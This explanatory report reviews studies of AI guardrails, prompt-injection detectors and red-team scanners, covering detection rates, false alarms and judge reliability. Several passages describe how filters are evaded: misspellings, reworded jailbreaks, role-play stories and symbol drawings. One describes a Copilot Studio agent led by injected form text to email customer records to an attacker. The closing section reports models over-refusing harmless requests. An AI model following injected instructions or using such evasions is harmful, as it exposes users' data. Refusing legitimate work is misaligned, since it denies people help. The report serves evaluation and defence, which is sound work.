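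The bigger uncertainty is whether a deployer would receive prompts like these. Young wrote them to sound like plausible business or research questions, and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. Some labels are also debatable. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). A company's security trainer could easily ask that. The labellers of the new prompts agreed closely with each other, but a deployer might disagree with them.

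Young concludes that guardrails should be judged mainly on their ability to generalise rather than on overall accuracy, and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 may suit deployments that expect new attacks. This seems wrong, because a coin toss would score 50% on both sets and show no drop, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did little better. The score on new prompts is more useful to buyers, and Granite Guardian 3.2 got half of those prompts wrong.

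Its scores were also low because it often gave no verdict. It called 49.9% of all the harmful prompts harmful and 12.5% safe, and the remaining replies, more than a third, said neither. In 11.1% of cases it started answering the prompt instead of judging it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guardrail did this in 13.6% of cases.

Qwen3Guard's collapse is hard to reconcile with *BELLS-O*, where the same model detected 94.9% of harmful requests in strict mode. More than half of the harmful requests in that test were newly written, so contamination from old public prompts can't fully explain the high score. Even if all of Qwen3Guard's misses had been on the new requests, it would still have detected more than 90% of them. The drop therefore can't be due only to the prompts being new.

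The kind of prompt probably matters more. *BELLS-O* left out borderline requests, whereas Young's new prompts mostly hide the harmful purpose behind a respectable one. The two tests may also have counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label differently. Young says the results can't prove contamination, and that a different mix of prompts or a real difference in ability could also explain them. Together, the studies suggest that Qwen3Guard recognises openly harmful requests well but does much worse when the wording gives the user an innocent reason to ask.

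### Learning what attacks look like

If some training datasets contain only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, a classifier can get many answers right without detecting harm, by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) assembled 18 datasets for testing detectors of malicious prompts and merged two of them, leaving 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. The study therefore also tested classifiers on whole datasets that were left out of training.

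Another way to find out what a tool has learned is to change a prompt's appearance but keep its meaning. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) at the Joint Research Centre tested 15 models, 13 of them guardrails, on 100 clearly dangerous English prompts and 100 harmless ones, first as written and then with various alterations.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of the dangerous prompts as written. When the researchers misspelled the important words, it missed between 6% and 13%, depending on the kind of misspelling, and 20% of the prompts got through with at least one kind. When they rewrote the prompts in indirect language, it missed 32%. At the time, the model accounted for more than half of all guardrail model downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

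IBM's Granite Guardian models appeared much more robust, missing no more than 5% of the misspelled prompts. But the smallest of the older versions also flagged 40% to 62% of misspelled harmless prompts, compared with 3% of the same prompts spelled correctly. It seems to have learned to associate unusual-looking text with danger. These false alarms could be worse than a few missed attacks for a deployer whose users type on phones or write in a second language.

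Bassani and Sanchez found a similar pattern with a published jailbreak. The same Granite model flagged every prompt that used the original version, whether dangerous or harmless. When they reworded the jailbreak but kept its logic, Granite went from missing none of the dangerous prompts to missing between 55% and 98%, depending on the version. This suggests that it had learned to recognise the original wording.

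Bassani and Sanchez caution against reading much into the good results, because testing 100 blatantly dangerous prompts can expose a weakness but can't show that a guardrail is robust in general. Attackers who adapt to a specific guardrail get past it more often than results on fixed test sets suggest.

### Rules for banks, courts and classrooms

Most safety tests use broad categories of harm, but a bank also has to worry about insider trading and a law firm about forged evidence. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *GUARDSET-X*, also known as *Poly-Guard*, to test for such concerns. They used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields. Other models wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same subject. The table gives detection rates for four of the 19 guardrails they tested.

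| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Education | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86.0% | 74.3% | 84.4% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 65.8% | 23.1% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 53.0% | 33.1% | 43.9% | 37.4% | 79.7% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Azure's results mostly reflect the scope of its main filters. Insider trading falls outside their four categories, so a bank can't rely on them to enforce its conduct rules. Amazon lets customers define their own forbidden topics, so a bank that did this would probably catch more than the table shows.

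Detection rates alone make some of the other tools look better than they are. In finance, Llama Guard 4's F1 score of 58.5 implies that over 40% of its alarms were false, compared with about 5% for Granite Guardian. No tool detected more than 56.1% of the violations in code generation, although several caught around 90% in cybersecurity. A buyer therefore can't safely infer a tool's performance in one technical field from its results in another.

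Two of the paper's nine authors have ties to Virtue AI, a guardrail vendor, but the comparison doesn't include a Virtue AI product. A larger concern is that language models wrote the examples. Real employees who break a policy may be vaguer about it or mention it in the middle of an otherwise ordinary task.

### Reasoning, documents and tool calls

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In an example from *TRACE*, a model works out how to hide mace from airport security and then refuses to tell the user. A deployer that displays or stores this reasoning may want a guardrail to check it, but most guardrails were trained on prompts and final answers.

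*TRACE* tested 18 guard models, whose average F1 score was 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on reasoning. WildGuard lost the most, falling from 86.4 on prompts to 59.6 on reasoning, while the larger YuFeng-XGuard model fell only from 88.3 to 84.3. Reasoning may be harder to classify partly because a model often discusses a dangerous idea in order to reject it. The reasoning labels may also be less reliable, since they come from a majority vote of three language models.

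The test reused existing prompts. The harmful ones came from a public dataset called S-Eval and the harmless ones from a separate collection of real conversations, so differences in style between the two could have helped the guardrails. Several of S-Eval's creators also helped build YuFeng-XGuard. That could have given it an advantage on the prompts, but it ranked only fourth on those. It ranked first on the reasoning and answers, which the researchers generated for the test.

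Many assistants also add retrieved documents to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that these documents changed guardrails' verdicts on an average of 10.9% of inputs and 8.4% of answers. Most of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A company whose assistant searches its files therefore needs to test the guardrail with those files in the prompt, because it may perform differently on the user's question alone.

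In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai, which makes software for switching between open guardrails, tested ten prompt-injection detectors on thousands of instructions hidden in emails and tables. Sentinel had an F1 score of 0.87 on emails and 0.03 on tables, where it caught 2% of the attacks. PIGuard, which also did well on injections in *BELLS-O*, caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables.

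However, the comparison can't show how often PIGuard would flag a harmless email, because every email and table contained an attack and all the harmless items were ordinary chat prompts. Most deployers would need to know that rate before scanning an inbox. PIGuard's published precision implies that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% in *BELLS-O*'s injection test. The type of harmless text may explain the difference, since *BELLS-O* also found that PIGuard flags many harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks.

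Mozilla.ai's second experiment tested two small judge models, which score a text against written criteria, on faulty tool calls, such as an agent choosing an irrelevant function or leaving out a required detail. On 13,054 test cases, GLIDER had an F1 score of 0.38. FlowJudge scored 0.09 when given no examples and 0.5 when given three.

FlowJudge also gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on identical inputs. Agreement between runs was about 0.27, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Mozilla.ai points out that neither judge was built for tool calls, so these results don't rule out a good detector. But they do show that writing criteria for a new task may not be enough to make a judge sold as customisable work on it.

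### Languages other than English

These tools don't seem to perform much worse in Chinese than in English. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 models had higher F1 scores in Chinese on both prompts and answers. But the Chinese items may have been easier, since the 17 included the early Llama Guard models, and there is no obvious reason for them to be better at Chinese. F1 also rises with the share of harmful items, so the comparison is fair only if that share was similar in both languages.

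The results are much worse for African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from adversarial questions written by doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. Language models turned these into rules for an assistant and conversations in which it follows or breaks them. The researchers then machine-translated the material into ten African languages. Each guardrail had to decide whether the assistant had broken the rules. The table gives F1 scores.

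| Guardrail | All in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The top-scoring tool classifies conversations using the deployer's rules, while the others use fixed categories of harm, which probably explains why some of them scored poorly even in English. Comparing each tool's scores in English and in other languages is therefore more informative than ranking the tools against each other. All five tools except PolyGuard scored lower outside English.

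Some of the loss may come from translation errors, since a mistranslated rule can turn a violation into acceptable behaviour and make the label wrong. Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic quality score to remove bad translations, but native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages. The study is good evidence that a score in English doesn't carry over to Ewe or Igbo, but weaker evidence of how much performance a deployer would lose.

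Main models have improved more than filters. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 recent models. For those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers differed by no more than one percentage point between widely used languages and those with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Both papers measured models' own refusals, although the second has "guardrails" in its title. The main model might therefore protect a Swahili-speaking user better than the filter in front of it does.

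### What retraining can fix and what a fixed test cannot show

Developers can fix many of these failures once they know about them. They may not need training data in every missing language. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier trained on translated examples in 13 languages and meant to cover 100. The method groups similar languages and uses training data from one or two in each group. Developers can also add misspellings and examples from finance or law to the training data, or build a guardrail that reads each deployer's own rules. They have to include harmless examples of the same kind, or the tool will flag harmless text just because it contains misspellings.

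A developer that repairs a tool by training it on a test set needs a new test set to show that the repair worked. Even a new fixed test can't show how the tool will handle the requests that a particular deployer's users will send next year. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail trained to work across several kinds of system, warns that good benchmark results don't guarantee safety in open-ended use.

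## What do the measured rates mean in a working deployment?

Attacks are common in benchmarks. About a fifth of the prompt-injection items that Waibl and colleagues used are attacks, and almost four-fifths of the items in their harmful-request test are harmful. In most deployments nearly every message is harmless, so false alarms can far outnumber real attacks even when the false-positive rate is low.

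### A million prompts

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a month, of which 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are harmless. The table applies the rates that Waibl and colleagues measured for the two best prompt-injection detectors in their benchmark.

| | PIGuard | Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 92.1% | 95.6% |
| False-positive rate | 0.3% | 14.4% |
| Attacks flagged | 921 | 956 |
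| Attacks missed | 79 | 44 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 2,997 | 143,856 |
| Share of flags that are right | 23.5% | 0.7% |

Lakera Guard catches 35 more attacks than PIGuard but flags about 141,000 more harmless prompts, or roughly 4,000 for each extra attack caught. If every flag blocks a message, Lakera Guard blocks one harmless message in seven. If staff review the flags at two minutes each, the work takes about 130 hours a month with PIGuard and about 4,800 with Lakera Guard.

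Papers call the share of flags that are right the precision. It depends on the share of prompts that are attacks (*p*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false-positive rate (*f*):

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When the share of prompts that are attacks (*p*) is tiny, the false-positive rate (*f*) matters far more than the detection rate (*d*). In this example, if a detector caught every attack but also flagged 1% of harmless prompts, only 9% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) argues that a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use is impractical. Here, that rate would block 30,000 harmless messages a month.

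A 1% error rate sounds low, so people often overlook how many false alarms it produces when real cases are rare. This mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) explains it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Even if the test never misses a case, only about 1% of positive results are right. For the same reason, the paper's detector for attackers who misuse a computer's built-in tools produced many more false alarms than its developers had expected.

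The figure of one attack in 1,000 is only an assumption, and the result changes a lot with it:

| Share of prompts that are attacks | PIGuard's precision | Lakera Guard's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 (roughly the mix in the test) | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.0% | 0.07% |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar drop for a detector they had trained themselves. Its F1 score was above 0.98, but its precision was 89% when one prompt in ten was an attack and 7% when one in 1,000 was. They call the lower attack rate realistic, but few deployers know their own rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about defences against deception, therefore recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests running checks only at high-value decision points, where attacks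 are likely to be a larger share of the inputs checked. For an AI agent, that might be just before it sends an email or makes a payment.

False alarms are more disruptive with agents, because a detector may scan every web page, file and email the agent reads. If an agent reads 20 items during a task and false alarms are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.3% per item would interrupt about 6% of harmless tasks, and a rate of 14.4% would interrupt about 96%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors for agents, reports the share of tasks with at least one flag for some of its tests. That share is closer to what users would notice than the rate per item.

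The same study reports each detector's detection rate at the threshold where 1% of harmless items raise an alarm. It sets that threshold using the same harmless items it then scores, and notes that this favours the detectors. A deployer has to choose a threshold before seeing future traffic, so the false-positive rate may be well above or below 1%.

### When real traffic differs from the test

PIGuard's false-positive rate of 0.3% comes from a test on 1,766 harmless prompts, and the margin of error runs from 0.1% to 0.5%. In the example, that means 1,000 to 5,000 false alarms a month and a precision between 16% and 48%. This range accounts only for chance variation between samples of similar prompts. In Mozilla.ai's test, PIGuard appears to have flagged about a quarter of the harmless chat prompts. If a deployer's traffic were similar, the tool would raise 250,000 false alarms a month, and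 fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

Shire and Kim show that a detector's false-positive rate can depend heavily on where the prompts come from. They ran their best detector on harmless prompts about security-related subjects from three public collections. It flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS, 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. They chose the subjects to provoke false alarms, so these rates aren't estimates for ordinary traffic. But the differences suggest that a company can't assume another company's false-positive rate will apply to its own users, even when both companies' users ask about similar things.

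Downloadable tools also had trouble with this material. On the full set of 1,472 harmless but awkward prompts, a detector from ProtectAI flagged 21.6% and another, DeBERTa-PI, flagged 80.4%. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 flagged 15.2%, but it caught only 37% of the attacks in the benchmark's main test. Deployers whose users are programmers or security staff will probably see more false alarms than a shop answering questions about deliveries.

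Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because Shire and Kim's detector gave about a third of the awkward prompts a score of 0.9 or more, and a threshold high enough to let them through would miss many attacks. They then retrained it with 419 extra harmless examples. Its false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on awkward prompts like those they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on those from public collections. A vendor could truthfully report the first improvement even if its customers noticed no change.

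### No false alarms in 300 prompts

Several tools in Waibl and colleagues' benchmark flagged none of the 300 ordinary harmless prompts. A tool with a true false-positive rate of 1% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing that, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is 0.049. The usual shortcut is the rule of three: if a test of *n* items finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 prompts that is 1%, or about 10,000 wrongly blocked messages per million. (Waibl and colleagues' limit of 1.3% comes from a more cautious formula.)

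Running the same prompts again doesn't lower this limit. Waibl and colleagues ran their content tests five times and got almost the same results each time, which shows that the tools are consistent, but the tests still covered only 300 different prompts. A tool that wrongly blocks questions about chemistry homework will pass every time if the prompts include no such questions. Rewording prompts has a similar problem. For the jailbreak set whose harmless prompts all disguise one sentence, the researchers concede that their margins of error are too narrow because the calculation treats the prompts as independent.

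A tester would need to run about 3,000 different harmless prompts without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. The prompts would also have to resemble the deployer's traffic, so the obvious source is logs of the deployer's own harmless messages, if privacy rules allow their use.

### What the model would have refused anyway

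Most benchmarks don't measure how often a guardrail catches attacks that the main model wouldn't have refused on its own. Waibl and colleagues test guardrails without a main model, and Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once it passes the detector, whether or not a model would have obeyed it. Young notes that many benchmarks rely on obviously harmful requests that a well-trained model would probably refuse without a guardrail.

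*Safe responses matter* (2026) presents a guardrail for models that handle images as well as text. The paper labels an example as unsafe only if the jailbreak worked. A harmful request that the main model refused counts as safe, so a guardrail gets no credit for blocking it. These labels come closer to measuring what a guardrail adds to the main model's own refusals. However, they depend on which main model is used, so a deployer that switched to one with weaker refusals would need new labels. Language models assigned the labels, so some may also be wrong.

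In the million-prompt example, suppose the main model resists 900 of the 1,000 attacks by itself. PIGuard misses 79 of the 1,000, but its detection rate doesn't reveal which 79:

| Attacks that PIGuard misses | Attacks that succeed | Successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Only ones that the model resists | 0 | 100 |
| A random mix | About 8 | About 92 |
| Only ones that beat the model | 79 | 21 |

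The middle row is the product of the two miss rates, 10% × 7.9% = 0.79%, or about eight attacks in 1,000. This is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that an attack that fools the model is no more likely than any other to fool the guardrail. If the same attacks tend to fool both, the guardrail prevents less. In the worst case, it stops only 21 of the 100 attacks that fool the model, despite its 92.1% detection rate.

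No equivalent figures seem to exist for a guardrail and a main model's refusals, but Waibl and colleagues' paired results allow a rough check for two supervisors. Of the 1,100 harmful requests, Qwen3Guard missed about 56 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b missed about 72. If their errors were independent, about four requests would have got past both. But gpt-oss-120b caught only 23 of the requests that Qwen3Guard missed, so about 33 got past both. A deployer that ran the two together and multiplied their miss rates would therefore expect only about a ninth as many harmful requests to get through as actually would.

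PolyGuard-Qwen would have helped even less as a second layer, because it caught only 12 of Qwen3Guard's 56 misses. This may be partly because the two are built on models from the same family. Some of the shared misses could also be requests that a reasonable person wouldn't call harmful, which would make the overlap matter less. That explanation doesn't work for text drawn in symbols, where 17 of 19 systems missed more than half of the harmful requests. Stacking several of those systems would protect against that disguise much less than you would expect from their average scores.

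A second layer also adds false alarms. If either of two filters can block a message and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, together they block between 1% and 2% of them. The combined rate is closest to 2% when the filters make different mistakes, which is also when the second filter is most likely to catch what the first one missed.

### From a flag to a prevented attack

A detection rate measures how often a tool flags something, and the deployer decides what happens next. In Check Point's survey, about a quarter of respondents had tools that could detect malicious prompts and raise an alert but couldn't block them, so an alert would help only if somebody read it in time.

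In the million-prompt example, a security team that can read 500 alerts a month, chosen at random, would find about 118 attacks with PIGuard. It would find three with Lakera Guard, even though Lakera Guard has the higher detection rate. Sorting the alerts by score might improve both figures, but only if the tool returns a useful score. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* warns that false alerts can bury the real ones, but it still recommends accepting more false alerts rather than missing attacks, if human analysts are available to review them. That is sensible for a team with enough analysts, but it's bad advice for a filter that blocks customers automatically.

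The response to a flag can matter as much as the detection rate. If an attacker tries 20 different attacks against a filter that independently misses 7.9% of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 81%. If the deployer suspends the account after the first flag, the attacker gets something through only if the first attempt works, which has a 7.9% chance. (Attackers can open new accounts, and suspending people over false alarms would be costly with either tool.)

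Deployers also need to decide what happens to a message when the guardrail is down, too slow or gives no usable answer. A filter that fails open lets the message through, and one that fails closed blocks it. In Waibl and colleagues' prompt-injection test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a verdict on only 1,336 of 2,228 prompts, and its detection rate of about 62% is based only on those. If verdicts were missing equally often for attacks and harmless prompts, a filter that failed open would catch only about 37% of attacks, and one that failed closed would block at least 40% of harmless messages.

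A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building agents, shows how a correct flag can fail to prevent harm. An attacker could type instructions into a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing company documents. An agent connected to the form would read the text as a command, look up customer records and send the data to the attacker's email address, as Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes. Capsule Security discovered the flaw (CVE-2026-21520), according to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, and Microsoft deployed a fix on 15 January 2026.

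A news report reposted on longform.social says the researchers found that data still leaked even after Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour as suspicious. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* specifies that the built-in prompt shield flagged the anomaly but did not block the action that followed. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-21520*, confirms that an attacker could see sensitive information without logging in. The claim about the flag seems to rest on the researchers' own demonstration, so the later accounts add little independent support. If that claim is right, a benchmark would have scored this attack as a success for the detector.

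### Evidence from the field

There is almost no public evidence on whether these tools reduce harm in use. No published study seems to compare incidents before and after an organisation installed a third-party guardrail, or to report a staged roll-out with a comparison group.

OrcaRouter (2026), which sells access to many models through one gateway, recommends introducing a guardrail in three stages. The deployer first observes its normal traffic, then runs the guardrail in "shadow" mode, which records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Once false alarms approach zero, the deployer turns blocking on. OrcaRouter says most customers get through the stages within weeks and keep the controls on, but it gives no incident rates from before or after. Keeping the controls on doesn't show that they work, because customers could also keep an ineffective tool, especially if it is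 free and rarely gets in their way.

Shadow mode is a good way to find false alarms, but it doesn't reveal attacks that the guardrail fails to flag. A deployer could also bring false alarms close to zero by loosening the filter until it catches very little. Because the main model still answers flagged messages in shadow mode, a deployer could check the logged answers to count how many flagged attacks worked, and so how many blocking would have prevented. Once blocking is on, flagged messages no longer reach the model, so the deployer can't make this count.

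Other figures from live systems are of limited use for judging guardrails. OrcaRouter cites data from another security company, Pillar Security, showing that 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data, but this doesn't measure how many attacks a guardrail stops. OrcaRouter also cites a 340% rise in prompt-injection attacks over a year, which it attributes to OWASP. If that is even roughly right, simple before-and-after comparisons would be misleading. A deployer that suffered 100 successful attacks one year would face 440 the next without a guardrail. A guardrail that stopped 70% of them would still let 132 through, so incidents would rise even though the tool was working.

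Comparing filtered and unfiltered traffic over the same period would avoid this problem, but it takes a lot of traffic. Suppose a provider splits the million prompts at random and applies PIGuard to half. The unfiltered half would have about 50 successful attacks. If PIGuard's errors were independent of the model's, the filtered half would have about four, and the benefit would be obvious. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, the filtered half would have about 40, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A company with 10,000 prompts a month would see about one successful attack a month without any filter, so it would learn very little even from a year-long comparison.

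## Have the evaluation suites themselves been tested?

Researchers have tested several widely used evaluation suites and found that much of the error comes from the automated judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded. Changing the judge can turn a poor score into a good one for the same system. A suite can also test the wrong thing, which an accurate judge doesn't fix.

### How a suite produces a score

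Suppose a bank wants to know whether customers could trick its chatbot into writing malware. An evaluation suite supplies prompts, such as 100 requests for malicious code, and an attack generator disguises them, for instance as role-play. The suite sends the disguised prompts to the chatbot and records the replies. An automated judge then labels each attack as a success or a failure. If 20 succeed, the attack success rate is 20%. The suite may combine this rate with results for other risks, such as leaks of personal data, into one overall grade.

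*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes the main design choices. Some suites send a fixed list of attacks, while others have a language model write new ones during the test. Suites can judge the replies with a simple rule, such as treating any reply that contains "I cannot" as a refusal, or with a language model that has written instructions. Rules take little compute and give consistent results, but they can't take a reply's meaning into account.

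NVIDIA's garak mostly uses fixed attacks and rule-based judges. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for building attacks, including ones in which a model keeps messaging the target until an attack succeeds. Promptfoo, which started as an independent open-source project, lets developers define tests in a configuration file and grades the replies automatically, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026). Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute, lets testers choose or write their own tests. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines ready-made benchmarks with tools for attacking a system by hand. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is more like a standard exam and gives each system one of five grades, from poor to excellent.

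Some companies supply both a test suite and the products that deployers test with it. For example, NVIDIA supplies both garak and NeMo Guardrails. The two connect, so a deployer can compare a model's results under different levels of protection. This is convenient, but the deployer then relies on NVIDIA for both the guardrail and the evidence that it works. However, garak's code is public, so outsiders can check it.

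### Four scanners, four different answers

Brokman and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu, ran garak, PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and Giskard's scanner on four models. The table shows the share of jailbreak attacks that each scanner counted as successful.

| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
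| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

GPT-4o's rate was 8% in one scanner and 55% in another. Command R looked like the weakest model in three of the scanners but ranked second best in PyRIT. Each scanner used its own prompts and its own judge, so either could explain the differences. A deployer can still use one scanner to compare two versions of its own system, but can't compare a rate from garak with a rate from PyRIT.

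The researchers labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to find out how often the judges were wrong. Garak did worst, with an error rate as high as 37% in detecting successful attacks. Some of the mistakes were basic. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another looked for a name followed by a colon and missed a successful attack because the model had left out the colon. The language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable but also made mistakes.

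All four scanners have changed since 2024, but a later test of garak found similar problems. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 replies from three models across 25 categories of attack. They scored each reply with both garak's default judges and a general-purpose model, Grok 4.1. The two scores differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six.

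The researchers then used GPT-5.2 to decide which judge was right. In the 22 categories with frequent disagreement, garak's default judges matched its verdicts 72% of the time and Grok matched them 89% of the time. These figures measure agreement with another language model, and Grok and GPT-5.2 may share some mistakes. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human reviewer on 93% of 200 sampled replies, but the reviewer was the paper's first author. Shared mistakes probably can't explain the largest gaps, such as the one on requests for malware, where garak's judges matched GPT-5.2 on 21% of replies and Grok matched it on 95%.

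Replacing the judges in only some categories raised the overall match to 88.6% and added just $1.66 to the cost of a scan. Replacing all of them cost $5.25 and did little better, partly because garak's own judges were more accurate in four categories. Several of the researchers also worked on the 2024 comparison, so the two studies aren't fully independent, but neither tested a Fujitsu product.

### How a judge can agree with people and still be wrong

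Language models may be better judges than simple rules, but studies disagree widely on how good they are. *GuidedBench* (2025) had two experts label a random sample of 700 replies to jailbreak attempts. Three language models agreed with the experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of the replies, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (93.4%).

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported much worse results. Its researchers attacked four open models with five methods and collected 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, human labellers considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper gives 22% as the harmless share, which seems to be a mistake.) The labelling rules were fairly generous to the judge, since they counted partial help and even instructions that wouldn't work as harmful. Four other safety judges from the literature did only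 slightly better than chance on average.

These results can both be right, because *GuidedBench* sampled from all replies, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked only at those that a judge had already flagged. Suppose a suite collects 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals that any judge would label correctly. The judge flags the other 100 as harmful and is wrong about half of them. It agrees with people on 95% of all replies, but the reported attack success rate is 10% when the true rate is 5%. Because *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked only at flagged replies, it can't show how many harmful replies judges miss.

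False alarms matter most for attacks that involve many attempts. One method in the study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies, it will flag about ten of the 10,000 even if all of them are harmless, and the suite would almost certainly record a successful attack.

Judges can also make a system look much safer than it is. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models judge the same 900 replies, labelling each as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge.

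On a second set of 900 replies, the small model Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the study's reference judge 78.0% of the time but never labelled a reply as compliance. A deployer using Llama as its judge would have concluded that no attack had succeeded, although the reference judge labelled 128 replies as compliance. The reference judge labelled 71.6% of the set as refusals, so a program that always answered "refusal" would have agreed with it almost as often as Llama did.

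The labelling instructions seem to have contributed to this failure. They listed fiction and role-play as signs of evasion, and several of the attacks were requests for stories containing harmful information. Small judges tended to label such a story as evasive even when it contained the information. The problem is easy to spot if a suite reports how many replies received each label, because hundreds of evasions and no compliance would show that the judge needs checking.

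Bin Safi is an independent researcher, and the study is a preprint without an agreed set of correct labels. Human labellers who checked a sample from each set found compliance rates of about 27% and 28%, well above the reference judge's figures, but each estimate is based on fewer than 100 replies. The highest compliance rate was still about two to three times the lowest when the three smallest of the eight judges were excluded.

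Some judges overcount successful attacks and others undercount them, so a deployer can't correct the score by a fixed amount. The error also depends on the subject and on the writing style of the model being tested. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change in style could raise the share of harmful replies that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at judging advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit violence. A bank should therefore have people label some of its own chatbot's replies before relying on a judge that works well for hate speech.

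### From many results to one grade

A single grade is easier to read than separate results but can hide what matters to a particular buyer. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes a service that grades AI models from A to F and rates each one separately for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. Transparency includes licence terms and published data sources. Depending on how the service weights the six ratings, a developer might raise its model's overall grade by publishing better documents, without making the model any harder to attack. A buyer worried about attacks would learn more from the security rating than from the overall grade.

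Sima says the service runs more than 200 adversarial prompts on each model. If ten of 200 attacks succeed, the measured rate is 5%, but because of chance the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. Two models with different grades might therefore be equally safe.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

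### Does the score measure safety?

The review by Bean and colleagues was mainly about construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a suite sends 100 harmful requests and counts refusals. A useless chatbot that answers every message with "I can't help with that" scores 100%. A better chatbot that refuses 95 of the harmful requests and answers ordinary questions scores 95%. The suite has measured how often each chatbot refuses harmful requests, which isn't the same as safety. Adding 100 harmless requests and reporting how many each chatbot refuses would distinguish the two.

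This happens with real models too, in a milder form. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones. A deployer that chooses a model by its refusal score alone will probably get one that also refuses more legitimate requests.

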